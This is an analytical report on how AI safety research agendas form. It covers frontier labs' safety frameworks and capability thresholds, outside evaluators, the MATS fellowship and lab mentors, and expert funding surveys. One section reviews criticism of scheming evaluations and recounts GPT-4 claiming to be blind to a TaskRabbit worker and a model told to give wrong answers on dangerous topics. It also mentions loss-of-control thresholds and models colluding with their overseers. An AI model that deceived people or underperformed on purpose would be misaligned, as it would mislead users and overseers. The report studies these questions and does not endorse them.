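Outside groups supply some of the tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025, lists the benchmarks Cybench and eyeballvul for hacking and METR's own RE-Bench for AI research. The think tank RAND has assessed biological risks. The AI company xAI worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit, on a set of biology and chemistry questions. xAI's standard for release is that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. A US national security memorandum called for similar tests, telling the country's AI Safety Institute to check whether models could automate the development of other models with cyber, biological, chemical or autonomous malicious capabilities.

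The tests may have come before the thresholds they match, since security researchers would have had reasons to measure hacking skills even without the frameworks. The link is easier to see for manipulation, which Google DeepMind added to its framework in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants.

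### The shared list

The table shows how many of the twelve companies in METR's comparison covered each risk. It also compares these risks with the four specified in the European Union's code of practice and with the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish a framework.

| Risk | Companies (of 12) | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
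| Biological, chemical and similar weapons | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | Yes | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Partly, under loss of control | No |
| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 | Yes | Yes, including acts that would be serious crimes if a human committed them |
| Manipulation | 2 | Yes | No |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | No | No |
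| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | No | No |

The companies agree closely on weapons and cyberattacks and much less on everything else. The count overstates the agreement on cyberattacks, since Anthropic's policy at the time listed them only as a subject for further investigation. Three of the twelve companies set no capability thresholds.

The three frontier labs' approaches to loss of control have since become more similar. OpenAI's 2026 document covers the EU code's four risks. Google DeepMind's covers the same risks but treats AI research and misalignment together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

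Companies can list the same risks but measure them against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon asks whether it gives more help than other publicly available research or tools. Suppose a new model helps a novice substantially, but no more than free AI tools already do. Because those tools are much better than anything available in 2021, the model could cross OpenAI's threshold but wouldn't cross Amazon's, even if both companies ran the same test and got the same score.

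### Who wrote the list

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes early tests of whether the model could act on its own | The group that became METR, working with OpenAI |
| 2023 | METR proposes that companies adopt frameworks | Nonprofit |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first one | Company |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its own, and 16 companies promise to write one at a summit in Seoul | Companies and governments |
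| July 2025 | The EU code names four risks | Regulators |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation | Company |
| May 2026 | OpenAI adopts the EU's four risks in its legal document | Company |

METR, an outside evaluator, had the idea for safety frameworks before any company had one. OpenAI credits METR's proposal, and Google DeepMind cites METR, the British government and its rivals' frameworks among its influences. METR has former lab staff, so it isn't a complete outsider, but the dates don't support the claim that companies chose which dangers to focus on and everyone else followed.

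The companies' influence grew once they had safety frameworks. These became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Risks covered by company policy can be slow to appear in law. Google DeepMind's first framework already included automated AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Two and a half years later, in November 2026, an updated bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, added self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

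OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The EU code then made manipulation one of its four risks, and OpenAI's 2026 legal document includes it. But this didn't create much demand for tests, because OpenAI set no levels for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. Such monitoring depends on usage data, which the company controls, so outside researchers can contribute less to it than to testing.

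People also move between the organisations that write, fund and follow the rules. Scott Singer led *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, with a large group of co-authors and advisers. By publication, two of them had moved to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and one each to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. Agreement between a company's framework, a state law and a grantmaker's priorities is therefore weaker evidence than if unconnected groups had reached it.

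### Thresholds that outsiders can't test

Outsiders can imperfectly test a released model's knowledge of biology through an ordinary interface, but they have much less information when a threshold concerns the company's own pace of research.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also considers the threshold met if, probably because of automation, AI progress speeds up to twice the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. If the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

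Measuring this requires records of the company's experiments, staff and computing power over several generations of models. Google DeepMind says it may use information about its own progress, as well as tests, to judge whether it has reached its equivalent threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a similar measure, which is achieving a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

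Outside evaluators can still measure how well a model does research tasks on a benchmark such as RE-Bench, but they can't tell from the score how much the model has sped up a company's research. Unequal access explains the narrowing of research better here than it did for scheming or hacking tests, because outsiders couldn't get the missing data from an open-weight model. Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its reports on these risks. A reviewer can check the company's argument but has a much smaller role than someone who designs a study.

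### Risks outside the list

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that harmed people in thousands of separate conversations would fall outside that definition however large the total harm, as would a hiring tool that treated one group unfairly across many employers.

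Anthropic leaves harms outside its safety framework to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind leaves them to its wider responsibility practices. The frameworks are deliberately narrow, so a harm's absence from them doesn't mean the company isn't studying it. But harms covered elsewhere have no threshold that could delay a release, so a worrying result about them carries less weight.

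A few policies go further. Cohere, a Canadian company that mostly sells to businesses, covers child sexual exploitation and illegally discriminatory outputs, while the chip maker Nvidia covers large-scale unlawful discrimination. xAI tests for sycophancy but lists it under loss of control. It also lists a test of honesty under pressure that others built, but its pass mark is very lenient, since it will release a model with a dishonesty rate below 50%.

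No company in METR's comparison lists interactions among many AI agents as a main risk. OpenAI comes closest, with a research category that includes a model colluding with the models meant to oversee it. Researchers have built tests of multi-agent behaviour without a company threshold to test against, including DeepMind's older Melting Pot and the recent experiments that put language models into games and markets. The growth of this work shows that an evaluation topic can attract researchers even if company policies don't include it.

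### Criticism of scheming tests

Some of the sharpest criticism of the evaluations has come from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares tests of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The researchers take the risk of scheming seriously, but argue that the evidence for it is too weak to support strong claims either way.

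A chimpanzee named Washoe had excited researchers in the earlier field by signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to confirm such results, recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unintentionally prompting the right signs, and funding collapsed after he published.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the web on the model's behalf.

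Summerfield and colleagues also object that some studies lack controls. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects, and it did, which is consistent with the model simply following instructions. Other studies give a model two conflicting goals, one of which sounds sinister. For these, they suggest a harmless control in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers in both cases, the worrying part of the original result may come from how the test was framed.

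Their last objection is to describing models as "pretending" or "knowing", which can make an ordinary result sound like evidence of a hidden mind. They also say that a small, close-knit group wrote much of the literature, and warn of groupthink. This resembles the critics' complaint about narrowing, but the cause would be shared beliefs rather than model access. Many of these experiments need only prompts and answers, so sceptics outside the labs could run their own versions.

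A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised studies agreed that the field needed better controls, but said their importance depends on a test's purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave. They matter less for showing that it can perform a sophisticated behaviour, and less still for red-teaming, where one clear failure disproves the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also defended describing models with words such as "believes" and "wants". A model may be playing a character, but users deal with that character, so its apparent goals matter.

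The reply works well for red-teaming but doesn't fully address safety frameworks. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely the model is to misbehave in ordinary use, and a contrived scenario can't show this. The researcher says good controls matter most in this case. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that some newer studies have added control conditions and statistics, and that a few researchers have preregistered parts of their analysis.

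### A useful standard or a premature one

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader objection to what the thresholds measure. It argues that the practices emerging for frontier AI often depart from established methods of managing risk and may undermine them. Safety standards for other products define risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. They start by setting out what a system is for, who will probably use it and how much risk is acceptable.

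A capability threshold covers only part of that process. Suppose two models get the same score on a hacking test, but one company gives its model to 20 vetted customers and the other to 20 million people. The risks differ despite the equal scores. Companies can account for this difference when they choose safeguards under their frameworks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they consider how they deploy a model. But the test, which is the part outsiders can most easily build, measures only capability. The EU code reinforces this focus on capability by requiring risk levels defined by capabilities, while making estimates of risk and measures of a model's tendencies optional.

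The case for shared tests is strongest in cybersecurity. According to the Carnegie report, models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Evaluators can check whether an attack worked, and OpenAI's threshold has already changed how the company handles a model. This evidence would justify many researchers working on cyber tests. In biology, researchers agree about the danger, but companies use different baselines, which makes results hard to compare.

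A common standard for loss of control and manipulation would be premature. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is exploratory, as are its risk levels for loss of control outside self-improvement. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong overall argument that the model is safe. Outside experts were split on OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework, with some praising its clearer categories and others raising concerns (Fortune, 2025). In areas this unsettled, researchers would probably learn more from a second or third way of testing than from another version of the first.

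Companies can easily change their own lists. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Laws change more slowly, so SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. This keeps legislators from writing an immature test into law, but it leaves much of the choice of test to the companies whose models have to pass it. California could offset this by paying for evaluators who choose their own questions, and the Carnegie report calls for a stronger evaluation ecosystem in the state.

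## Fellowships and mentors employed by labs

Many people now enter AI safety research through fellowships, which pair newcomers with established researchers for a few months. Frontier labs employ some of the best-known mentors, so the labs' agendas could spread to people who never work for those labs. MATS, the largest technical fellowship, led more of the safety papers counted at three machine-learning conferences than any other organisation.

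### From application to job

Applicants to MATS first pick broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory, then apply to streams, each with its own agenda and one or more mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. According to MATS, mentors often interview or test applicants, then rank those they want, and the final matching uses both the mentors' rankings and the applicants'.

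MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project, mostly in Berkeley or London, and often aim to produce a paper. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that about 75% stay on for at least another six months. MATS received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers for summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

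A mentor's opinion matters a great deal when fellows look for jobs. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations had too few senior researchers to train juniors, so they preferred candidates who had already worked with someone they trusted. They gave much more weight to an assessment from a known safety researcher than to praise from a professor. Technical organisations mostly wanted "iterators", MATS's word for people who run experiments quickly on established agendas.

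Labs also pay well and have been hiring quickly. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer would earn around $350,000 a year at a lab, compared with $100,000 to $170,000 for a research scientist at FAR.AI. He believed, however, that METR paid over $300,000 for most roles. He said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while FAR.AI was doubling.

Anthropic also runs a fellowship, through which Shone and Dunlap did their work on single neurons. Kidd thought it accepted about 2% of applicants. He recommended several other programmes as preparation for MATS, including Astra, LASR Labs and SPAR. Some people have taken part in more than one of these programmes. According to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, Joseph Bloom was one of Neel Nanda's fellows, later mentored at LASR Labs and now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Nina Panickssery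 was a MATS fellow, joined Anthropic and has since mentored for both SPAR and MATS. Lab staff can therefore influence newcomers through programmes that no lab runs.

### What fellows work on

Kidd gave approximate shares for the cohort running in January 2026 and named some of its mentors. The table lists those mentors' employers by research area.

| Research area | Share of cohort | Employers of mentors Kidd named |
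|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 27% | METR, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
| Interpretability | 26% | Google DeepMind, Timaeus, Goodfire, Simplex |
| Oversight and control | 18% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research |
| Agency (agent foundations and cooperative AI) | 12% | None |
| Governance | 10% | None |
| Security | 9% | None |

The MATS cohort was spread quite evenly across the six areas, with an effective number of areas of 5.5. Agency made up 12% of the cohort, while Arb Research estimates that theory, safety by construction and multi-agent work together account for 4% to 7.5% of the field's staff. The categories don't match exactly, but unorthodox technical agendas seem to get a larger share of MATS places than of jobs.

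Kidd named people from memory, so the table can't show what proportion of mentors work for labs. MATS's *Anthropic* lists 11 mentors in that company's stream, and MATS had 100 mentors in summer 2026. If the stream had about 11 mentors that summer, Anthropic supplied roughly a tenth of the total. Of the 11 listed, nine include AI control among their interests, ten include "misalignment science", which covers model organisms, and only three include interpretability.

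MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* shows how many people applied to the main kinds of empirical stream for summer 2026. People could apply to several kinds, and the figures exclude Nanda's stream, which selects its fellows separately.

| Research area | Streams | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
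| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 (2.8%) |

Even excluding the most famous interpretability mentor, interpretability had about 76 applicants per stream, compared with 48 for control. Applicants who only wanted the best chance of a place would have done better to choose control. Of the 2,203 applicants, 687 selected the theory track. Selecting a track takes little effort, and most theory applicants probably selected others as well, but a lack of interested newcomers doesn't seem to be the main reason that theory has so few staff.

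### Who chooses the mentors and fellows

More researchers want to be mentors than MATS can take. For winter 2024–25, according to MATS, 87 people applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but the programme expected to admit 80. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, the labs' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also took some people rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that the advisers were biased.

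That winter, MATS accepted a smaller share of applicants working on interpretability than of those working on evaluations, oversight and control. Interpretability was the most fashionable subject at the time, but the labs also like the subjects MATS favoured. A commenter on the post objected that outsiders could not judge the advisers from statistics that did not name them, and MATS later named some of them.

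The advisers' views now matter more because MATS turns down most prospective mentors. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* gives a mentor acceptance rate of 100% for summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. Kidd said the selection committee, now 20 to 40 people, had tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, although many of its members work on governance. He thought governance research was harder to do well. Advisers might also give low ratings to an agenda with few results so far, since they would have little evidence to judge it by.

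The scoring of fellows also favoured experience close to existing agendas. In summer 2026 MATS calculated a score for each applicant to the empirical track:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

It first multiplied research skills by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants each had 8 out of 10 for everything, the one with directly relevant experience would score 8 and the one from a distant field would score 6.4. Only about the top 600 applicants went on to the mentors, so an applicant from a distant field needed to be much better at something else. The rule favours people whose experience matches what the streams already do, whether or not the mentors work for labs.

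### Who chooses the project

Streams differ in how much choice they give fellows. The table is based on MATS descriptions for summer and autumn 2026.

| Stream | How fellows get a project |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before giving their preferences. Fellows can pitch too. |
| Google DeepMind, one mentor | Fellows choose from a fixed list and work in teams. |
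| Google DeepMind, another mentor | The mentor offers about five projects and will consider fellows' own ideas. |
| Redwood Research | Mentors assign projects by default but will listen to pitches. |
| Asymmetric Security | Mentors set the direction, and fellows decide how to pursue it. |
| Alignment Research Center (theory) | Mentor and fellow agree on a project that fits the centre's goals. |
| Abram Demski (agent foundations) | Demski and the fellow settle on a topic by the second week. |

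The Google DeepMind mentor with the fixed list warns applicants not to expect to work on their "own research idea during MATS". But Redwood and Asymmetric Security, which are not frontier labs, also assign projects. The theory streams give fellows more say in their projects, which suggests that the type of research affects fellows' choice at least as much as the mentor's employer does. Academic programmes also organise research training around mentors' interests. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, lists seven mentors for its internship so that applicants can say whom they would like to work with.

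Labs still influence what fellows work on when lab staff write the project lists. A fellow in the Anthropic stream may have dozens of projects to choose from, but most come from people who work on Anthropic's problems.

### Where alumni go

MATS's surveys don't give a reliable figure for the share of alumni hired by frontier labs. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes answered a survey, a response rate of 46%. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The 49% includes both people on the labs' safety teams and people at other organisations.

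The low response rate leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total. The true share working or interning on alignment or control could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the nonrespondents did, to 76%, if all of them did.

A 2025 MATS survey of alumni received 123 replies, though successful alumni were probably more likely to respond. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Those answers fit what employers said about references.

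Kidd said that 80% of 446 alumni had permanent jobs in AI safety, although he included independent researchers living on grants. By late 2026 MATS gave a figure of 75% for everyone who had taken part before that year. According to MATS, around 10% of alumni have co-founded safety organisations or research teams, more than 30 in all.

### One mentor's co-authors

Co-authorship is a rough measure of a single mentor's reach. In a recount of *Sparse Coding*, from Arb Research's 2025 review, Nanda is a co-author of 12 of the 43 papers and posts. Three more list Arthur Conmy or Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who also work at Google DeepMind, bringing the three researchers' total to 15.

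MATS says Nanda has worked with around 60 of its fellows. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that they included Conmy, who now has a MATS stream too. Methods can spread from mentor to newcomer this way, as they do in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

But Nanda's co-authors also tested and questioned sparse autoencoders. Judging mostly by their titles, three of the 12 papers propose a new design or a cheaper substitute, and four use dictionary methods or related tools to study models. Another four test the method or question what it finds, including the study of 113 tasks and the shared benchmark. The last one deals with misleading results from crosscoders, so it could count as a fifth critical paper. By the same rough standard, about six of the other 31 papers are critical, or a fifth, compared with at least a third of Nanda's.

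Lee Sharkey, a member of the original Conjecture team who worked outside the frontier labs, first brought sparse autoencoders into MATS. Sharkey was the last author of the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which MATS features on its website, and has mentored at MATS for years.

### Fellows who started something else

Some MATS fellows have founded new research agendas, while others have joined existing ones. Jesse Hoogland helped start developmental interpretability after becoming interested in the subject at MATS, and now runs Timaeus. Marius Hobbhahn, another former fellow, says that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Apollo is weaker evidence of varied research than Timaeus because it specialises in scheming evaluations, which the labs also want.

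Evan Hubinger, who moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Anthropic around that time, mentored both Hoogland and Hobbhahn. Kidd called Hubinger probably the strongest force at MATS for developing "connectors", people who create new agendas. A mentor who works for a lab can evidently still help fellows start something different.

According to *The bar at MATS*, connectors, who start new research agendas, seem to have become a smaller share of each cohort, but their number has generally grown with the programme because MATS tries to choose varied mentors. If so, MATS is training more people to start new agendas, even as a larger share of each cohort works on established ones.

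Some mentors also work on subjects far from the labs' main programmes. Besides Demski and the Alignment Research Center, MATS has had mentors from LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers pursuing ambitious agendas, which would suit work that can't produce a paper in one summer. The residency is too new to have shown results.

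Other programmes specialise in unusual ideas. Kidd praised PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, for using money from Coefficient Giving to back long shots in interpretability and the study of agency. AI Safety Camp also supports unorthodox projects, but it can still attract people who want to work on popular topics. One MATS graduate in the 2024 survey had gone there to work on interpretability.

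### Why programmes want lab mentors

The best argument for lab mentors is that some are very good at mentoring. In winter 2023–24, 38% of fellows told MATS that mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme. According to the 2024 alumni survey, the most helpful mentors had more experience and more time for their fellows, and several were safety researchers at labs. Nanda reports that five of the eight fellows in one of his cohorts had little previous experience of mechanistic interpretability but were doing very well by halfway through.

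A ready-made project also saves time in a programme of 10 to 12 weeks. The Google DeepMind mentor who offers about five projects tries to pick ones that matter for safety and that a fellow can realistically finish. Lab staff also know the practical constraints on a safety method. In MATS's hiring interviews, people said that a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't study how labs handle these trade-offs in production.

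Kidd also thinks the field's main agendas are still its most promising. He supports a varied portfolio and says researchers have concentrated too heavily on favoured agendas in the past. But he thinks a strong iterator would be making a mistake by abandoning good experimental work to search for a new paradigm. In Kitcher's terms, the main methods still have room for more people.

MATS's hiring study gives some reason to doubt this. According to the study, training people who set research agendas may be worth more to the field than adding people to existing agendas. Most of the technical organisations in the study expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. Some employers also said that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Fellows who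 always take a project from a list have little chance to show whether they can work independently.

Skill and feedback are good reasons to have lab researchers as mentors, but fellows can get both while working on their own ideas rather than the labs' questions. At least one mentor at Google DeepMind is willing to supervise a fellow's own idea.

### Mentors, prestige or jobs

Fellows could end up working on the labs' agendas because mentors choose the projects, because applicants want to work with famous mentors, or because applicants have already prepared for the jobs that exist. The available figures can't separate these explanations. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who accepted a place in summer 2026, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Fellows' preferences clearly matter, but someone could rank a stream first for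 its subject, its mentor or the job it might lead to.

Following those fellows for a few years would help show whether mentors influence what fellows work on. Another 24 of them joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. If they still worked on that stream's subject two years later, their mentors had probably influenced them. If they had gone back to the subject of their first choice, they had probably made up their minds before they arrived. MATS could also compare fellows who narrowly got a place with the 63 people on the waiting list, who were presumably similar.

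Mentors who change employers could show whether a lab's prestige attracts applicants. Fabien Roger, for example, works on AI control at Anthropic and previously worked at Redwood Research, which specialises in it. If a mentor like him gets many more applicants after joining a lab, while still working on the same subject, the likely reason is the lab's name or the prospect of a job there.

To isolate the effect of jobs on applicants' choice of subject, researchers would need a change in hiring unrelated to research results. Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders wouldn't work, because applicants could have lost interest after reading the same negative results. A headcount limit would be better, and MATS learned in interviews that internal rules had stopped some large organisations from hiring even though they had the capacity to grow. If applicants moved away from those organisations'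 subjects soon after such a limit, the reduced hiring would probably be the reason.

None of these explanations requires unequal access to models, but unequal access could make lab mentors more attractive. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalls that Ethan Perez, a mentor there, helped by "getting access to more models or to lots of compute budget". Kidd says computing power is rarely a problem at MATS, so access to models is probably the scarcer benefit. But model access doesn't explain Nanda's influence on sparse autoencoder research very well, because outsiders could do much of that work on open models.

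## What researchers and critics report

Fellowship records show whom newcomers work with, but not why they chose a subject or which ideas they gave up. The main evidence on those points comes from the accounts of researchers and critics, who disagree about how narrow the field is and who narrowed it.

### A community older than the closed models

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the people behind much AI safety work as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four ways the community forms and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, Ahmed's group was also studying how alignment researchers work.

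The study opens with an imaginary student who reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a campus group and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models, hoping to reduce the risks, and spends evenings reading papers from the forums.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the AI safety community to the early 2000s. Its members draw on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the far future) and the study of risks to humanity's survival. Donors helped it grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many of its organisations, projects and media. The fund closed after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

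The community's shared beliefs are another possible explanation for the narrowing, besides model access. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so these beliefs could lead people in all three to choose the same problems even if everyone had the same access. This would also explain why people complained about uniformity before the best models were private. Both explanations can be true, since a lab that hires from the community may share its priorities and also control the models.

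In their abstract and introduction, Ahmed and colleagues write of "mutually reinforcing" practices but don't use the word "monoculture". Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits the study with identifying "potential epistemic monoculture risks". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* also states the findings more strongly than the study does, citing it as evidence of a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* uses "monoculture" for the dominance of deep learning in AI research as a whole.

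A study of one community can't show how much of the field is outside it. Most recent conference papers on safety are by people with no detectable link to the established safety organisations and funders, although that community may still influence what they study.

### What experts would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which areas deserve more money. The project, based at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covered 105 technical areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025 the team invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or at nonprofits.

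Respondents picked the subjects they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first was whether solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings, for a maximum score of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question.

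The respondents' top five topics were forecasting new abilities as models grow, testing whether models help with weapons of mass destruction, testing for deception and scheming, monitoring AI agents, and testing hacking skills. Frontier labs work on all of these, so the respondents mostly agreed with the labs about direction. They agreed less with how researchers divide their time. The table compares the respondents' rankings with each topic's share of safety papers in the three-conference count.

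| Topic | Ranks of related areas (out of 76) | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 7, 8, 11, 17, 18 | 1.9% |
| AI control | 15 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 22 | 0.2% |
| Interpretability | 13, 29, 39, 40, 50, 55, 60 | 28% |
| Robustness | 26, 36, 51, 65 | 25%, including red-teaming |
| Scalable oversight | 32, 43, 47, 63, 69 | 27%, including alignment training |

The three topics with the fewest papers rank above most areas in the three topics with the most. The main exception is testing and applying interpretability methods, which ranked 13th. Several teams were doing this with sparse autoencoders that same winter. The analysis of features and circuits, which those autoencoders were meant to support, ranked 60th.

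Some of this mismatch is expected, because the survey asked about extra money, and another $10 million may add little to an area that is already well funded. However, that would only lower an area's score for likely progress, and feature and circuit analysis also scored lower on importance, with 3.43 compared with 4.43 for multi-agent evaluations. Respondents disagreed about feature and circuit analysis more than about any other area except verifiable AI architectures, which include guaranteed-safe AI.

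The other heterodox agendas received much less support in the survey. Verifiable architectures ranked 45th, decision theory 53rd and embedded agency, a central subject in agent foundations, 59th. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year budget puts long-term research at a disadvantage. Even so, the experts who chose to rate these theoretical areas gave them only middling importance scores, between 3.5 and 4.

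The exact ranks are sensitive to individual ratings. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If one had given it 3, the area's score would have fallen from 21.25 to about 18.4, putting it in sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional.

Their ranking also contains nothing on fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy, because hardly any respondents rated the survey's 20 areas under those headings. The omission therefore does not show that experts considered these subjects unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many machine-learning academics in the sample may have skewed the results towards topics popular in their own field.

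Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on dangerous capabilities, five said the main obstacle to research was a lack of funding for top talent. One respondent wanted support for independent and academic groups to work with the most advanced models. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that access was not everyone's main complaint.

A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked experts about risks rather than research. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. According to a forum summary, 272 experts considered 24 risks. Even assuming practical safeguards, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and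 the centralisation of power.

The labs' safety frameworks cover the first two of those risks but set no thresholds for the other three. That supports the critics' view that company priorities leave out serious dangers. But AI safety researchers don't necessarily need to work on all of them, since governments may be able to do more about unemployment through taxes and benefits than anyone could by studying models.

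### Present harms, agents and resilience

Some ethics researchers who think present harms are being crowded out blame the industry. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both connected with the research institute Data & Society, introduced the journal issue containing the study by Ahmed and colleagues. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports their argument that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say.

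Ethics papers kept their share of the conference total while safety research grew, so the data doesn't show that safety has literally crowded out ethics. The critics have a stronger case about evidence from deployed systems, which very few safety papers use.

The dispute is partly about what belongs in the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety research, including, for example, a study of biased hiring software. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their work. Someone who accepts it would see one varied but poorly connected field, while someone who prefers a narrower definition would see two separate fields.

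Technical dissenters worry instead that safety researchers assume too much about what advanced AI will be like. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, writes that safety studies place problems in a "dangerously narrow frame" because researchers assume that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. Evolution turned animals into single actors that struggle to survive, but it did not shape AI systems. If he is right, researchers should pay more attention to systems that solve hard problems without being single agents with their own goals.

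Drexler's criticism applies to agent foundations as much as to the labs' tests for scheming, because both concern agents that pursue goals. Moving people from lab agendas to heterodox ones might therefore not fix the problem he describes.

Daniel Filan, an expert interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, had doubts about building everything around language models. He recalled that many people expected general intelligence to resemble AlphaGo when that Go-playing system was the most exciting advance in AI, and he thought they might be making the same mistake again. If so, safety methods designed for language models could turn out to be of little use.

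Two other interviewees thought researchers should concentrate on language models regardless of how likely another design might be. Researchers can already study how language models go wrong, but they can't experiment on a kind of system that nobody has invented. Language models have become far more capable since the interviews ended in February 2024, which strengthens the case for studying them.

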